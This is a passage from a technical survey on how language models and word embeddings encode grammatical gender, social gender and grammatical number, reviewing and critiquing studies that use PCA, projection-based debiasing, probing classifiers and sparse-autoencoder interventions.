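Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, avoided this problem by applying PCA to pairs of words that differ mainly in gender. They used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John".

Suppose a pair has the vectors $a$ and $b$. The method subtracts their midpoint $(a+b)/2$ from each, which leaves $(a-b)/2$ and $-(a-b)/2$. Whatever the two words have in common, such as being about parents, cancels out. If $\delta_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, the method then finds the eigenvectors of

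$$C=\frac14\sum_i\delta_i\delta_i^\top .$$

The first component is the direction that the differences share most. Subtracting each pair's own midpoint keeps this shared part. Ordinary PCA on the ten differences would be a mistake because it first subtracts their mean, which would leave nothing if all ten were identical.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one component explained most of the variance among the differences. For ten random vectors, the shares declined gradually from one component to the next. A simple formula gives an idea of how well the pairs agreed. If all differences have length one and any two of them have the same cosine $c$, the first component's share is

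$$\frac{1+9c}{10}.$$

A share of 50% then corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44, or an angle of 64 degrees. The pairs clearly have something in common, but their differences are far from parallel. One reason is that some words have other uses, such as "man" as a verb in "man the station".

The first component in this analysis is gender because the researchers chose pairs of words that differ in gender. If they had chosen pairs such as "cat" and "cats" or "car" and "cars", it would probably have been number. A PCA of a whole vocabulary involves no such choice, so Musil's verb component shows how the Czech embedding table is organised, while a gender component from matched pairs does not. The share of variance also refers only to differences within the ten pairs, and the same direction could account for a tiny fraction of the variance among all words.

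The direction also mixes meaning with stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that fit a stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They checked whether each word was closer to "she" or "he". For vectors of length one, this is a linear classifier with weights $x_{\text{she}}-x_{\text{he}}$. It was right for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped ones.

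In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the analysis with GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. When they removed the first component from the vectors, the average size of neutral words' scores on the gender direction fell almost to zero. Removing any later component alone had hardly any effect. If the gender direction is itself the first component, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' work, both effects of removing components follow from the arithmetic, because removing a direction from a vector reduces its score on that direction to zero, while removing a perpendicular direction leaves the score unchanged.

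Kresin and colleagues' other, more informative measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares a word's average cosine similarity to a list of male words with its average cosine similarity to a list of female words. These associations remained after they removed the first component, and changed irregularly as they removed more. So even in English, one direction does not contain all the information that embeddings contain about men and women.

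### One component or two in language models

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to contextual embeddings from four open language models released in 2024. They left out one of the ten pairs, "Mary" and "John", because they later tested the direction on first names. For each remaining pair, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each word and copied every sentence with the other word substituted. They then averaged each word's embeddings over the same 6,000 contexts, so the differences within pairs do not come from the surrounding text.

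The first component explained between 32% and 42% of the variance, whereas each of nine equal components would explain 11%. In Mistral-7B the first component stood out less, and An and colleagues suggested that the first two together captured gender better.

They then tried to predict whether 470 first names were mostly female or mostly male. A logistic regression received either a name's whole embedding or only its score on one direction. The table shows its accuracy on held-out names:

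| Model | Whole embedding | First component | Second component | Average of the two | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 63.3% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

In three of the models, a single number per name worked about as well as the whole embedding, or better. The whole embedding can do worse because it gives the classifier thousands of numbers for each of only about 330 training names, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns in the training set.

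In Mistral-7B the first component lost about six points. This fits the suggestion that the model needs two components, but the experiment didn't test it. The average of two components is still a single direction, and because the sign of each component is arbitrary, the average could just as easily have been their difference. If the second component had the wrong sign, its information would have cancelled part of the first's. Giving the classifier both scores as separate inputs would settle the question.

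Stereotypes in the context also affect where vectors fall along this direction. When a prompt mentioned a name, gave the person an occupation and then repeated the name, the name's vector shifted towards the female end for occupations held mostly by women and towards the male end for those held mostly by men. Clearly male or female names generally shifted less than ambiguous ones.

An explicit statement of gender does not always have this effect. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and used a linear support vector machine to find a direction separating male from female words. Male and female meaning became linearly separable around the twentieth pass through the training data, although the information was spread over many dimensions. In sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (she is a plumber), the vector for "plumber"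 often stayed on the male side, even though the model had access to the whole sentence. A contextual embedding's score on a gender direction may therefore reflect the gender usually associated with the word rather than the gender stated in the sentence.

### Two directions for Spanish and French

In a language with grammatical gender, comparing matched pairs of words no longer isolates male and female meaning. Spanish "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man) differ both in the sex of the person they refer to and in the articles and adjectives around them. Grammatical gender also affects nouns for things. "Luna" (moon) is feminine and often follows "la", as "mujer" does, which brings the two words' vectors closer together.

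*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetci, 2020) measured the size of this effect. In Spanish, the association test gave 2.38 for masculine and feminine nouns, compared with 0.13 for the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family. Lemmatising the training text, which removes most agreement, reduced the association between grammatical gender and male or female words to below 0.2. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) also warns that grammatical gender can distort measurements of social bias.

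Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated one direction for male and female meaning and another for grammatical gender in Spanish and French fastText vectors. They found the first by running PCA on the differences between matched pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre". Most nouns have no partner of the other gender, so they found the second by applying linear discriminant analysis to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. This analysis predicted grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

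The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, which is a substantial overlap, since two random directions in vectors of 300 numbers would rarely have a cosine above 0.15. Zhou and colleagues' choice of words would produce some overlap anyway, because the matched pairs differ in grammatical gender as well as meaning, and the long lists of nouns include some for people, such as "woman".

To separate the two, they removed the grammatical part from the direction for meaning:

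$$d_s=d_{\text{PCA}}-(d_{\text{PCA}}\cdot d_g)\,d_g,$$

where $d_g$ is the grammatical direction with length one. The result $d_s$ is perpendicular to $d_g$. With a cosine of 0.389, this takes away $0.389^2$, or about 15%, of the squared length of $d_{\text{PCA}}$.

In a plot of some Spanish words along both directions, masculine and feminine nouns for things were on opposite sides of the grammatical direction, but most were near zero on the direction for meaning. Words for men and women, including occupations, were on opposite sides of both. One would expect this if agreement and meaning contribute separately, although the plot shows only a few words.

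The subtraction is also valid only if everything along $d_g$ is grammar. If female meaning also changes a vector partly in that direction, the subtraction removes some of that meaning. Nouns like "sentinelle" would make a better test, because their grammatical gender doesn't depend on the sex of the person.

Another result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that the embeddings contain more than agreement. They scored occupations in Spanish and in English by how strongly each leaned towards male or female words. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.45, even though Spanish agreement can't explain the English scores. "Nurse" and "mathematician", for example, each leaned the same way in Spanish as in English.

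### French nouns and adjectives that change gender

*Distributional Effects of Gender Contrasts Across Categories* (Mickus, Bonami and Paperno, 2019) compares gender changes in French nouns and adjectives. The nouns "candidat" and "candidate" mean a male and a female candidate. "Grand" and "grande" are the masculine and feminine forms of an adjective meaning "tall" or "big", and in "une grande table" (a big table) the feminine form has no female meaning.

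They trained word2vec on 14 billion words of French and subtracted each masculine word's vector from that of its feminine counterpart. They averaged these differences separately over all noun pairs and all adjective pairs. Adding the noun average to the vector for "marchand" (merchant) should give a vector close to that of "marchande". If gender changed the vectors of nouns and adjectives in the same way, the adjective average would work equally well.

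It worked significantly worse, and the average for nouns also worked worse on adjectives. This first experiment used 120 noun pairs and 4,874 adjective pairs. The changes in adjectives seemed more regular than those in nouns, but only by one of two measures.

Most adjectives can describe both people and things, so Mickus and colleagues looked at how each adjective is used. Across 15,624 adjective pairs, the more often an adjective described people, the more its change resembled the average change for nouns. They then trained new vectors that separated uses describing people from uses describing things. In these vectors, adjectives for things changed most regularly. Nouns for people changed at least as regularly as adjectives for people, which reversed the first conclusion.

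Adjectives for things are regular partly because of how they were selected. To get a group of comparable size, Mickus and colleagues chose a tight cluster of 101 pairs from more than 5,000, and adjectives with similar uses probably change in similar ways. They report that selecting adjectives for people in the same way made little difference to the results. The relation across all 15,624 pairs doesn't depend on this selection, so it is better evidence that making a French word feminine changes its vector differently when the word describes a woman than when it agrees with "table".

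### Gender of things in contextual embeddings

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to isolate grammatical gender by using only nouns for things, 5,988 in Spanish and 5,998 in French. They took contextual embeddings from the last layer of BERT-type models, including CamemBERT for French and BETO for Spanish. Each noun appeared in ten short templates with neutral content and in sentences from Wikipedia. The templates keep the topic constant, but their articles and other words still agree with the noun in gender. The estimated gender direction may therefore reflect the article as well as the noun's own gender.

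They estimated the grammatical direction $d$ in three ways: as the difference between the mean vectors of masculine and feminine nouns, with linear discriminant analysis, and with a linear support vector machine. They then removed it from every vector $e$:

$$e'=e-(e\cdot d)\,d.$$

The noun reduction score is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that this removes. The occupation score is the share that remains of the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress), so 1 is the best result on both. The averages over all models and settings were:

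| Estimator | Noun reduction | Occupation score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.930 | 0.821 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the difference of means is the best estimator of grammatical gender. Whether the scores support this depends on the axis along which they measured the gaps, which they describe in two ways. Where they introduce the scores, they project the new vectors back onto $d$. But since $d$ has length one,

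$$e'\cdot d=e\cdot d-(e\cdot d)(d\cdot d)=0.$$

This holds for every word and any direction, even a random one. On that axis, all three estimators would have a noun reduction of 1 and an occupation score of 0. The published occupation scores are between 0.795 and 0.869, so they can't have been measured on that axis. When Xiao and Li give the formula for noun reduction, they refer instead to a "raw semantic gender direction", an axis for male and female meaning, which is the only one of the two axes that fits the published figures.

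The difference of means still has a built-in advantage. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean vectors of the two genders and $s$ the axis for meaning. The gap along $s$ is $s\cdot\Delta$ before the removal and

$$s\cdot\Delta-(d\cdot\Delta)(s\cdot d)$$

after it. If $d$ is the difference of means scaled to length one, $d=\Delta/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the second term equals the first and the gap is zero, whatever $s$ is. Xiao and Li estimated $d$ on four fifths of the nouns and tested it on the rest, so the two differences of means were not quite identical and the score could fall short of 1. They also tried giving less weight to nouns with strong male or female associations, which moves $d$ away from the plain difference of means. As the formula would lead one to expect, the unweighted versions scored between 0.948 and 0.989, while the weighted ones went as low as 0.815.

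Linear discriminant analysis has no such guarantee, and its low score doesn't mean that it is worse at identifying gender. In the earlier example, the means of the two genders differed by 2 on a gender axis and by 1 on a noisy topic axis. Discriminant analysis gave the topic axis no weight and was far more accurate than the difference of means. Suppose the axis for meaning lies halfway between those two axes. Removing the direction from discriminant analysis then closes two thirds of the gap, a score of 0.67, while removing the difference of means closes all of it and scores 1, despite being the less accurate classifier.

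For the same reason, the scores do not support Xiao and Li's view that grammatical gender is a shift between two groups of nouns rather than something a linear classifier can separate. Accuracy on held-out nouns would be the relevant measure. Noun reduction is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the original gap along the meaning axis was.

The occupation scores are more useful, because the occupations played no part in estimating $d$. Removing the difference of means for things reduced the gap between male and female occupations by 18%. Removing a random direction would have reduced it by almost nothing, so the directions for grammatical gender and for male and female meaning overlap. But most of the difference between "actor" and "actriz" along the axis for meaning lies outside the direction for grammatical gender. If the occupation pairs differ on average exactly along $s$, the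 share removed is the squared cosine between $d$ and $s$, which gives a cosine of about 0.42. This is close to the 0.389 that Zhou and colleagues found in static embeddings, although the models and word lists were different.

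## Grammatical number, and whether models use what can be read from their vectors

Most nouns have a singular and a plural, so researchers can check whether the vector changes in the same way from "chat" to "chats" as from "table" to "tables". They can also change the grammatical number encoded in a noun's vector and see whether the model then picks a different verb form.

### Number as an offset

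In the vectors that Mikolov and colleagues studied, the plural seemed to add roughly the same vector to "apple" as to "car". Liu and Lareau (2025), in *Disentangling lexical and grammatical information in word embeddings*, looked for such offsets in contextual embeddings of French. They treat the vector $w$ of one occurrence of a word as a sum,

$$w\approx l+g,$$

where $l$ belongs to the dictionary word and $g$ to its grammatical form. "Chats" would then be a vector for "cat" plus a vector for plural nouns. Both parts are unknown at the start, so the method estimates each by removing the other:

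1. Average the vectors of all plural nouns. Their meanings differ and mostly cancel out, which leaves a rough $g$ for the plural. Do the same for the singular.
2. Subtract the right $g$ from every occurrence, then average what remains over all occurrences of "chat" and "chats". This gives $l$ for "cat".
3. Subtract $l$ from every occurrence and average the remainders over all plural nouns, which gives a better $g$.

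Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the vectors stop changing, usually after five or six rounds. French adjectives and verbs have several properties at once, so step 2 subtracts the average for their exact combination, such as feminine plural.

Liu and Lareau applied this to 14,472 word forms in example sentences from a French lexical database, covering 1,468 nouns, 202 adjectives and 299 verbs. The vectors came from the last layer of CamemBERT. Subtracting $g$ reduced the average distance between different forms of the same word by 8% to 14%. For random pairs of different words, also in different forms, the reduction was 4% to 9%. The last column of this table, which is not in their paper, gives the reduction in the square of the average distance:

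| Pairs | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction in square |
|---|---|---|---|
| same noun | 5.30 | 4.71 | 5.9 |
| random nouns | 6.70 | 6.41 | 3.8 |
| same adjective | 4.72 | 4.34 | 3.4 |
| random adjectives | 6.78 | 6.50 | 3.7 |
| same verb | 5.66 | 4.82 | 8.8 |
| random verbs | 7.14 | 6.48 | 9.0 |

Liu and Lareau expected random pairs to change little, and they take the larger percentages for forms of the same word as evidence that the method works. But if the plural is a shared offset, removing it should also bring "chat" closer to "tables". When differences in meaning have nothing to do with differences in form, the average squared distance between two occurrences is

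$$\text{mean}\,\lVert l_1-l_2\rVert^2+\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2 .$$

Removing $g$ deletes the second term, which is the same whether or not the two words match. The adjectives and verbs fit this prediction closely, and the nouns fit it less well. The random pairs therefore support the idea of an offset better than their percentages suggest, because those percentages are lower mostly as a result of the words starting further apart.

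For nouns, the offset accounts for about a fifth of the squared distance between a singular and a plural occurrence of the same word. Much of the rest must come from differences between the sentences they appear in.

The reverse test is harder to interpret. After subtracting $l$, words that share a grammatical property were 32% to 45% closer together, while random pairs that differ in the property were less than 10% closer. But subtracting $l$ removes the nouns' meanings, so it should bring almost any two of them closer. Based on the study's other distances, a singular and a plural of different nouns should have ended up between 4 and 5 apart, but the study reports 6.73. The baseline for random pairs may have been calculated differently.

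It is also unclear how much of the plural offset comes from the noun itself. Goliakova and Langlois could not recover grammatical number from CamemBERT's last layer when they entered words on their own. In full sentences, some of the offset probably comes from neighbouring words such as "les".

### Changing a vector to see what happens

A clean offset between singular and plural vectors, or a classifier that recovers the number of French nouns with 98% accuracy, shows that the vectors encode number, but not that the model uses this information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention.

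Suppose a model has to continue "The dogs in the park" with "is" or "are". "The" has no number and "park" is singular, so the information that the subject is plural has to come from "dogs". If $x$ is the vector of "dogs" and $d$ is a number direction of length one, the experimenter can remove the component of $x$ along $d$, as Xiao and Li did with gender, or add a multiple of $d$ to get $x+\alpha d$.

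The outcome is the change in $\ln\frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})}$, a log ratio that is positive when the model gives "is" the higher probability. If removing $d$ from "dogs" raises this ratio, the model was using something that lies along $d$. Any damage to a vector might change the model's predictions, so the effect has to be larger than that of removing a random direction. A lack of effect is less informative, because the model may have another copy of the information. In French, for example, it could get the noun's number from "les".

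Amini and colleagues changed the sentence instead of the vector. Their program changes a noun's gender or number and every word that agrees with it, so "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes "la programadora talentosa". The rest of the sentence stays the same, even when the result is implausible, such as a man giving birth to six babies. In all three models, changing a noun's gender or number moved its vector along a few directions.

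On ordinary text, a classifier predicted gender from the vector of a whole sentence with more than 90% accuracy. When Amini and colleagues added the altered sentences to the data, accuracy dropped to around 60%, close to chance. The classifier had probably relied on other words that tend to occur with one gender. These experiments show how a word's form affects the vectors, but not how the vectors affect the model's choice of words.

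### Removing part of speech from BERT

Removing one direction may leave the same information along others. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the directions it uses. Each round replaces every vector $x$ with the nearest vector for which $Wx=0$, where $W$ contains the latest classifier's weights. Babazhanova and colleagues applied this method to word2vec-type vectors.

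Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors of 7,500 words associated with men, 7,500 associated with women and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier told the male words from the female ones with 100% accuracy before the removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds. They had chosen the words by their position along the direction from "she" to "he", so the initial 100% isn't surprising. A classifier with a hidden layer still scored 85.0% after the removal. The inner layers of a language model can also combine information in nonlinear ways, so they might still pick up gender information that a linear classifier can't.

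So many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the difference between the two class means. This worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. Once two groups have the same mean, any weighted sum of the vector's components has the same average for both, so a linear classifier has little basis for telling them apart.

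Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative nullspace projection to test whether BERT needs part of speech to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer's vectors, passed the results to BERT's output table, and counted how often it still gave the right word. In the test shown here, the word was visible in the input, and BERT gave the right one about 94% of the time before any removal:

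| Property removed | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Right words after removal | Right words after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

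The starts and ends of phrases are easy to recover from the vectors, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used it. Across the six properties they studied, classifier accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property.

Part of speech did matter. It also mattered when the word was hidden and BERT had to guess it from the context, which is the task it was trained for. Removing the 12 classes then lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. The drop was very uneven:

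| Hidden word | Before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% | 83.5% |
| adjective | 46.4% | 34.6% | 42.6% |
| verb | 46.7% | 35.0% | 44.9% |
| noun | 42.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% |

Variance in an embedding table is a poor guide to how much the model relies on a category. Articles barely affect the table's leading components, yet removing part-of-speech information made BERT much worse at predicting determiners, the class that includes articles. The removal had little effect on predicting nouns, which make up much of the vocabulary. In about 12,700 positions that held determiners, conjunctions or punctuation marks, the number of nouns and verbs BERT predicted rose from 200 to 3,982 afterwards.

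The damage may not have come from part of speech alone. In the visible-word test, removing the 12 classes meant deleting 264 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing the 45 classes meant deleting 585. The random control matched the number of directions deleted but not the amount of variance. If part-of-speech directions lie close to the leading components, as Babazhanova and colleagues found, deleting them removes more variance than deleting the same number of random directions. Random directions with the same total variance would be a stricter control.

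Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct part of speech back to the model and retrained the output step. When the word was visible, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the loss of part of speech is at least enough to explain the damage. When the word was hidden, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. This second recovery is weaker evidence, because the correct label gave the model information about the hidden word that BERT never had.

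The layers where a classifier finds a property may also differ from the layers where the model uses it. For hidden words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although classifiers could recover that information well only in the last layers.

### From a plural noun to a plural verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced number from a noun's embedding to the choice of a verb. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small English model with six layers and 512-dimensional vectors, and used sparse autoencoders to find the directions to change.

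A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Bondielli and colleagues used on Llama, rewrites a vector $h$ as a combination of a few features, each of which is a direction. One common version computes

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d .$$

The list $z$ has a strength for every feature, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. $z$ has thousands of entries, many more than $h$, and the features' directions need not be perpendicular, unlike principal components. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained separate autoencoders for the embedding table, the output table and the parts of each layer.

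Most of these autoencoders reproduced 80% to 90% of the variance. But autoencoders trained on Pythia before it had learned anything did about as well, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have to do with grammar. Testing whether they do requires changing the features and seeing what happens.

The test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of one noun. Some had a phrase between subject and verb ("The man in the park ..."), some had a relative clause ("The man that the dog sees ..."), and some stopped inside the clause, so that the next verb had to agree with the nearer noun ("The man that the dog ..."). Comparing only "is" with "are" could confuse number with tense, since both words also form the progressive ("is running"). Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore combined $\ln\frac{P(\text{singular})}{P(\text{plural})}$ over 367 verbs into a measure they call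 $B$, which gives more weight to verbs the model was likely to use and less to changes that altered which verb it chose.

To test a feature, they took the plural sentence and gave the feature the strength it has in the singular one. The effect is the share of the gap that this closes:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{B(\text{plural sentence, feature changed})-B(\text{plural sentence})}{B(\text{singular sentence})-B(\text{plural sentence})}.$$

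A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model chooses verbs as if the noun were singular. They did the same in the other direction, giving a singular noun the plural strength. The table shows the strongest feature in the embedding table of each of the three models they tested:

| Model and change | "The man in the park ..." | "The man that the dog sees ..." | "The man that the dog ..." |
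|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, plural to singular | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-70M, singular to plural | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, plural to singular | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, singular to plural | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plural to singular | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, singular to plural | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

This is strong evidence that all three models use number from the noun's input embedding. Changing this static vector, before the model has combined it with any other word, affects which verb the model chooses. Subject-verb agreement, which Elman's network achieved in 1991, can therefore be traced back to the noun's input embedding in these models, at least for simple English sentences.

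In Pythia, the first layer then turns the plural features of "dogs" into a new set of plural features, still at the position of "dogs". Later, *attention*, the part of each layer that copies information between words, carries the number to the last word before the verb, where it strengthens features that favour plural verbs. In the output table, one feature favours singular verbs such as "includes" and "is" by default, and a plural subject acts mainly by suppressing it. Another feature favours "are", "have" and "do", along with French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno".

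When other words separate the subject from the verb, Pythia also uses a second route, which passes through the word just after the subject. This route copies the subject's plural onto every word of a following relative clause, even where it interferes with agreement. In "The lawyers that the minister ...", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the plural copied from "lawyers" makes a singular verb less likely. Deleting the copied feature at the last word before the verb made singular verbs more likely, which is consistent with the feature causing the interference.

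Solinsky and Pakhomov could not explain how attention finds the right noun. They deleted features one at a time from the vectors that determine which word attention copies from. The deletion cut the transfer of number by more than half for 11.0% of the features and 11.6% of random directions, so the features were no better than chance.

They also found that a feature can affect the output even when the model doesn't normally use it. When they turned up a feature in Pythia's fifth layer, it strongly promoted plural verbs. But in sentences like "The man that the dog sees ...", its normal strength followed the number of "dog", not that of "man", the subject of the next verb. The model therefore does not use the feature to make that verb agree with its subject. They required a feature both to affect the verb and to have clearly different strengths in singular and plural sentences.

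### Whether the singular is the default

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, which is how linguists often describe number in human languages. Nearly all the number features the two researchers found in the embedding tables were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The only exception was one feature in Llama, in sentences that stop inside the relative clause. For longer sentences, they also found some singular features in Pythia.

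The scarcity of singular features may come partly from the autoencoder. It can use only a few features per vector, so if singular nouns are more common, it saves features by marking only the plural, however the language model itself represents number. The offset between singular and plural can't show which number is the model's default either, because it lies along the same line in both cases.

The effects on verbs are better evidence. In Pythia, removing the plural from a noun changed the verb much more than adding it did. Eight plural features passed the threshold in sentences like "The man that the dog sees ...". Their separate effects add up to 3.6 towards the singular but only 0.8 towards the plural. Overlap between the features would inflate both totals, so it can't easily explain the difference. Pythia seems to use a plural verb only when most of the plural features are present, and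 otherwise defaults to the singular.

Gemma has the same asymmetry, but Llama, the largest of the three, does not. Adding Llama's main plural feature had more effect than removing it in all three kinds of sentence. So the claim of a singular default holds well for Pythia and fairly well for Gemma, but for Llama it rests mostly on the shortage of singular features.

Pythia's plural features also differ in meaning. One is highest for plural nouns for people, such as "men", "women", "children" and "workers", but it seems to cover groups of people too, since "companies" and "governments" are on the same list. Setting this feature to the strength it has for the singular closed 53% to 56% of the gap, though most of the example sentences have people or animals as subjects, which may favour it. Another feature is highest for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third for words from art, religion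 and learning, such as "songs" and "churches".

A single plural offset for all nouns would be an average over these features. In Pythia, that average would hide much of the difference between them. It would fit the larger models, Gemma and Llama, better because each has one dominant number feature that works in all three kinds of sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split single features into several near-copies, so some of the division in Pythia may be artificial.

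### Interventions on gender

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender and tense in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and property, they trained a linear classifier on sentences and found the 32 features that most affected its output. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the 32 for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

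They then removed all the features that at least two languages shared. In Llama, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features with the widest reach lowered it to 64%, so a small set of shared features accounts for most of the drop. However, this test measures only which features the classifiers rely on, and the model may not use the same ones to write.

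Brinkmann and colleagues came closer to testing whether models use this information. They forced a single feature to a high or low value while the models translated between English, French and German, and also Turkish for number and tense. This often changed the targeted property in the translation, for example from a singular verb to a plural one, and rarely changed the other properties. For some properties, one feature wasn't enough. They also had to set features far outside their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the translations.

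The gender examples in this experiment used first names and pronouns, such as "Louis a accepté, parce qu'il" (Louis accepted because he) and "Charlotte a accepté, parce qu'elle" (Charlotte accepted because she). Changing "il" to "elle" in these examples changes the person's sex. The result is evidence that the models use male and female meaning across languages, but it doesn't show that they use the grammatical gender of nouns like the French "table".

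German articles provide a test of grammatical gender. "Der" serves several combinations of gender and case, as the masculine article for a subject and the feminine article for an indirect object or a possessor. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) changed the weights of six models instead of their vectors. They calculated how the weights would have to change for a model to prefer a different article, such as "die" instead of "der" before a masculine subject. From many sentences, they learned one direction of change for each swap and trained it not to affect any other combination of gender and case.

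Applying a change learned for one combination frequently shifted the articles in others too, and changes for different combinations affected many of the same weights. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between articles and contexts instead of an abstract rule.

Spillover alone doesn't exclude a rule, though. If a model stored a noun's gender once and used it in every grammatical case, making the noun feminine should change all its articles. But a rule would turn "dem", the masculine article for an indirect object, into "der", while an association with the trained word would make "die" more likely even where it is wrong. In models that see the whole sentence, the method often treated a swap of "der" and "die" the same way whether it came from a change of gender or of case, which suggests that word forms matter. Some of that similarity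 is inevitable, however, since both swaps raise the score of one word and lower the score of the other.

Neither experiment changes the gender in a noun's own vector the way Solinsky and Pakhomov changed number. No one appears to have published an equivalent test on nouns for things, such as moving the vector of "table" along the gender direction to see whether the model switches from "ronde" to "rond". Sukumaran and colleagues came closest, using invented French nouns. They updated only the embedding table, so whatever the model learned about a noun's gender must be in that table, but the experiment does not show whether it lies along the direction a classifier would find.

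## Patterns that come from frequency, spelling or the choice of words

When articles, nouns and verbs lie apart on a PCA plot, their vectors differ, but not necessarily because of grammar. Words can also separate by frequency, since articles are far more common than most nouns, or by spelling, since French feminine nouns often end differently from masculine ones. The researcher may have left out words that would have made the groups overlap. A classifier's accuracy can mislead for similar reasons. Most of these explanations lead to distinct predictions that researchers can test.

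### Common and rare words

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found the same pattern in static embeddings from word2vec, GloVe and several other methods. The vectors have a large part in common, since the length of their mean is between a sixth and a half of their average length. After subtracting the mean, Mu and Viswanath found that roughly the first ten of 300 components had much more variance than the rest. On a plot of the first two components, common and rare words lie in visibly different places, though the paper reports no correlation between frequency and position.

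One likely reason is that training adjusts the vectors of common words far more often. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the vectors of the 100 most common words settle fastest, while those of most rare words keep a trace of their random starting values. Words also increasingly group by frequency as training goes on. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) measured how much each word piece's vector varied between saved versions of a model. In Pythia and SmolLM2, which predict the next word, this variation correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of frequency. The correlation was weaker in EuroBERT, which learns to fill in hidden words.

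A component that reflects only word frequency can still correlate with part of speech. Suppose a component gives every common word a score of 1 and every rare word a score of −1, and that 600 of 1,000 verbs are common but only 400 of 1,000 nouns are. Verbs then average 0.2 and nouns −0.2, so the component has a correlation of 0.2 with the label "verb". With 2,000 words, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.05. But nouns and verbs that are equally common have the same score, so the correlation comes entirely from frequency.

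A researcher could expose this by pairing each verb with a noun that is about equally common and repeating the analysis on the matched words. In the invented case, the correlation then drops to zero.

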